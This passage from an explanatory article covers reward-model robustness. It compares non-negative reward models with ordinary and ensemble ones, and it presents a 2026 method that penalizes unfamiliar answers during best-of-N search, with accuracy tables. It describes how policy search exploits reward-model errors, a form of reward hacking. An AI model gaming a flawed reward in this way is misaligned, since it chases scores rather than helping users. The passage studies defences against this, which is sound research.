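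The table shows accuracy on new comparisons from the training collection and on three unfamiliar benchmarks. The first three rows use an older model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 comparisons, and the last three use its successor, trained on 400,000.

| Training comparisons | Reward model | Familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
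| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| 40,000 | Non-negative | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 76.6% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 76.9% | 83.9% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| 400,000 | Non-negative | 78.8% | 88.2% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

The improvement was large with the weaker model and little data, but much smaller with the better model and more data. The new reward model also relied less on length. On a test where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This addresses one of the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

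Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the original model and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with this reward. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 31%, with the rest tied. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so it can't show how much of the gain is due to the new method. On standard tests, one of the two policies gained 5 percentage points in following instructions but lost 1 to 3 points on three others.

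These results show that the reward model makes better predictions on unfamiliar data, but not that it is more uncertain there. A prior that favours weights near zero gives little probability to an unexpected harm, as does a narrow prior on the delivery robot's weight for grass. Weights also can't be negative, so a new factor can't itself lower an answer's reward. The reward can fall only if other factors become weaker.

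### Penalizing unusual answers

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended measuring how far an answer is from familiar ones, and a 2026 method does this for best-of-N sampling. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features. It learns only from typical answers, so its errors should be larger for unusual ones. The search then uses

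cautious score = learned reward − λ × squared prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses an older technique in reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching states it can't yet predict.

Yu and colleagues trained the second network on a language model's answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, harder math problems from MATH-500, and the mostly non-mathematical tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy for any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

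| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the search with the reward model alone failed almost completely. The penalty prevented more than half of the drop in performance, although the second network had never trained on such tasks. This is the most direct evidence so far that a measure of unfamiliarity can remain useful during a search. However, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best on both unfamiliar tests. The penalty could limit the damage from the reward model's errors but couldn't make its scores informative.

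Part of the benefit may also come from penalizing answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the cautious score moved it down to 996th. The answer did not follow the required format, which Yu and colleagues consider a likely reason for its large penalty. A flawed answer in the usual format might not be penalized as heavily.

Versions of the second network close to the reward model's full size predicted its features with about half the error of the small ones, but led to slightly lower accuracy at N = 512. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that predicts too well also predicts the features of unusual answers. Training the second network to predict a random network's features gave at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own.

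Unlike a posterior, this penalty doesn't use people's preferences. Millions more comparisons between ordinary answers would not shrink it for an unusual one, which is an advantage over the linear model, which gives a confident prediction for the fast trip. But even if people approved an unusual answer many times, its penalty would stay the same until the designer added such answers to the second network's training data. The penalty also depends on the reward model's features, so if these barely distinguish 5 from 50 milligrams, the dangerous answer gets almost no extra penalty.
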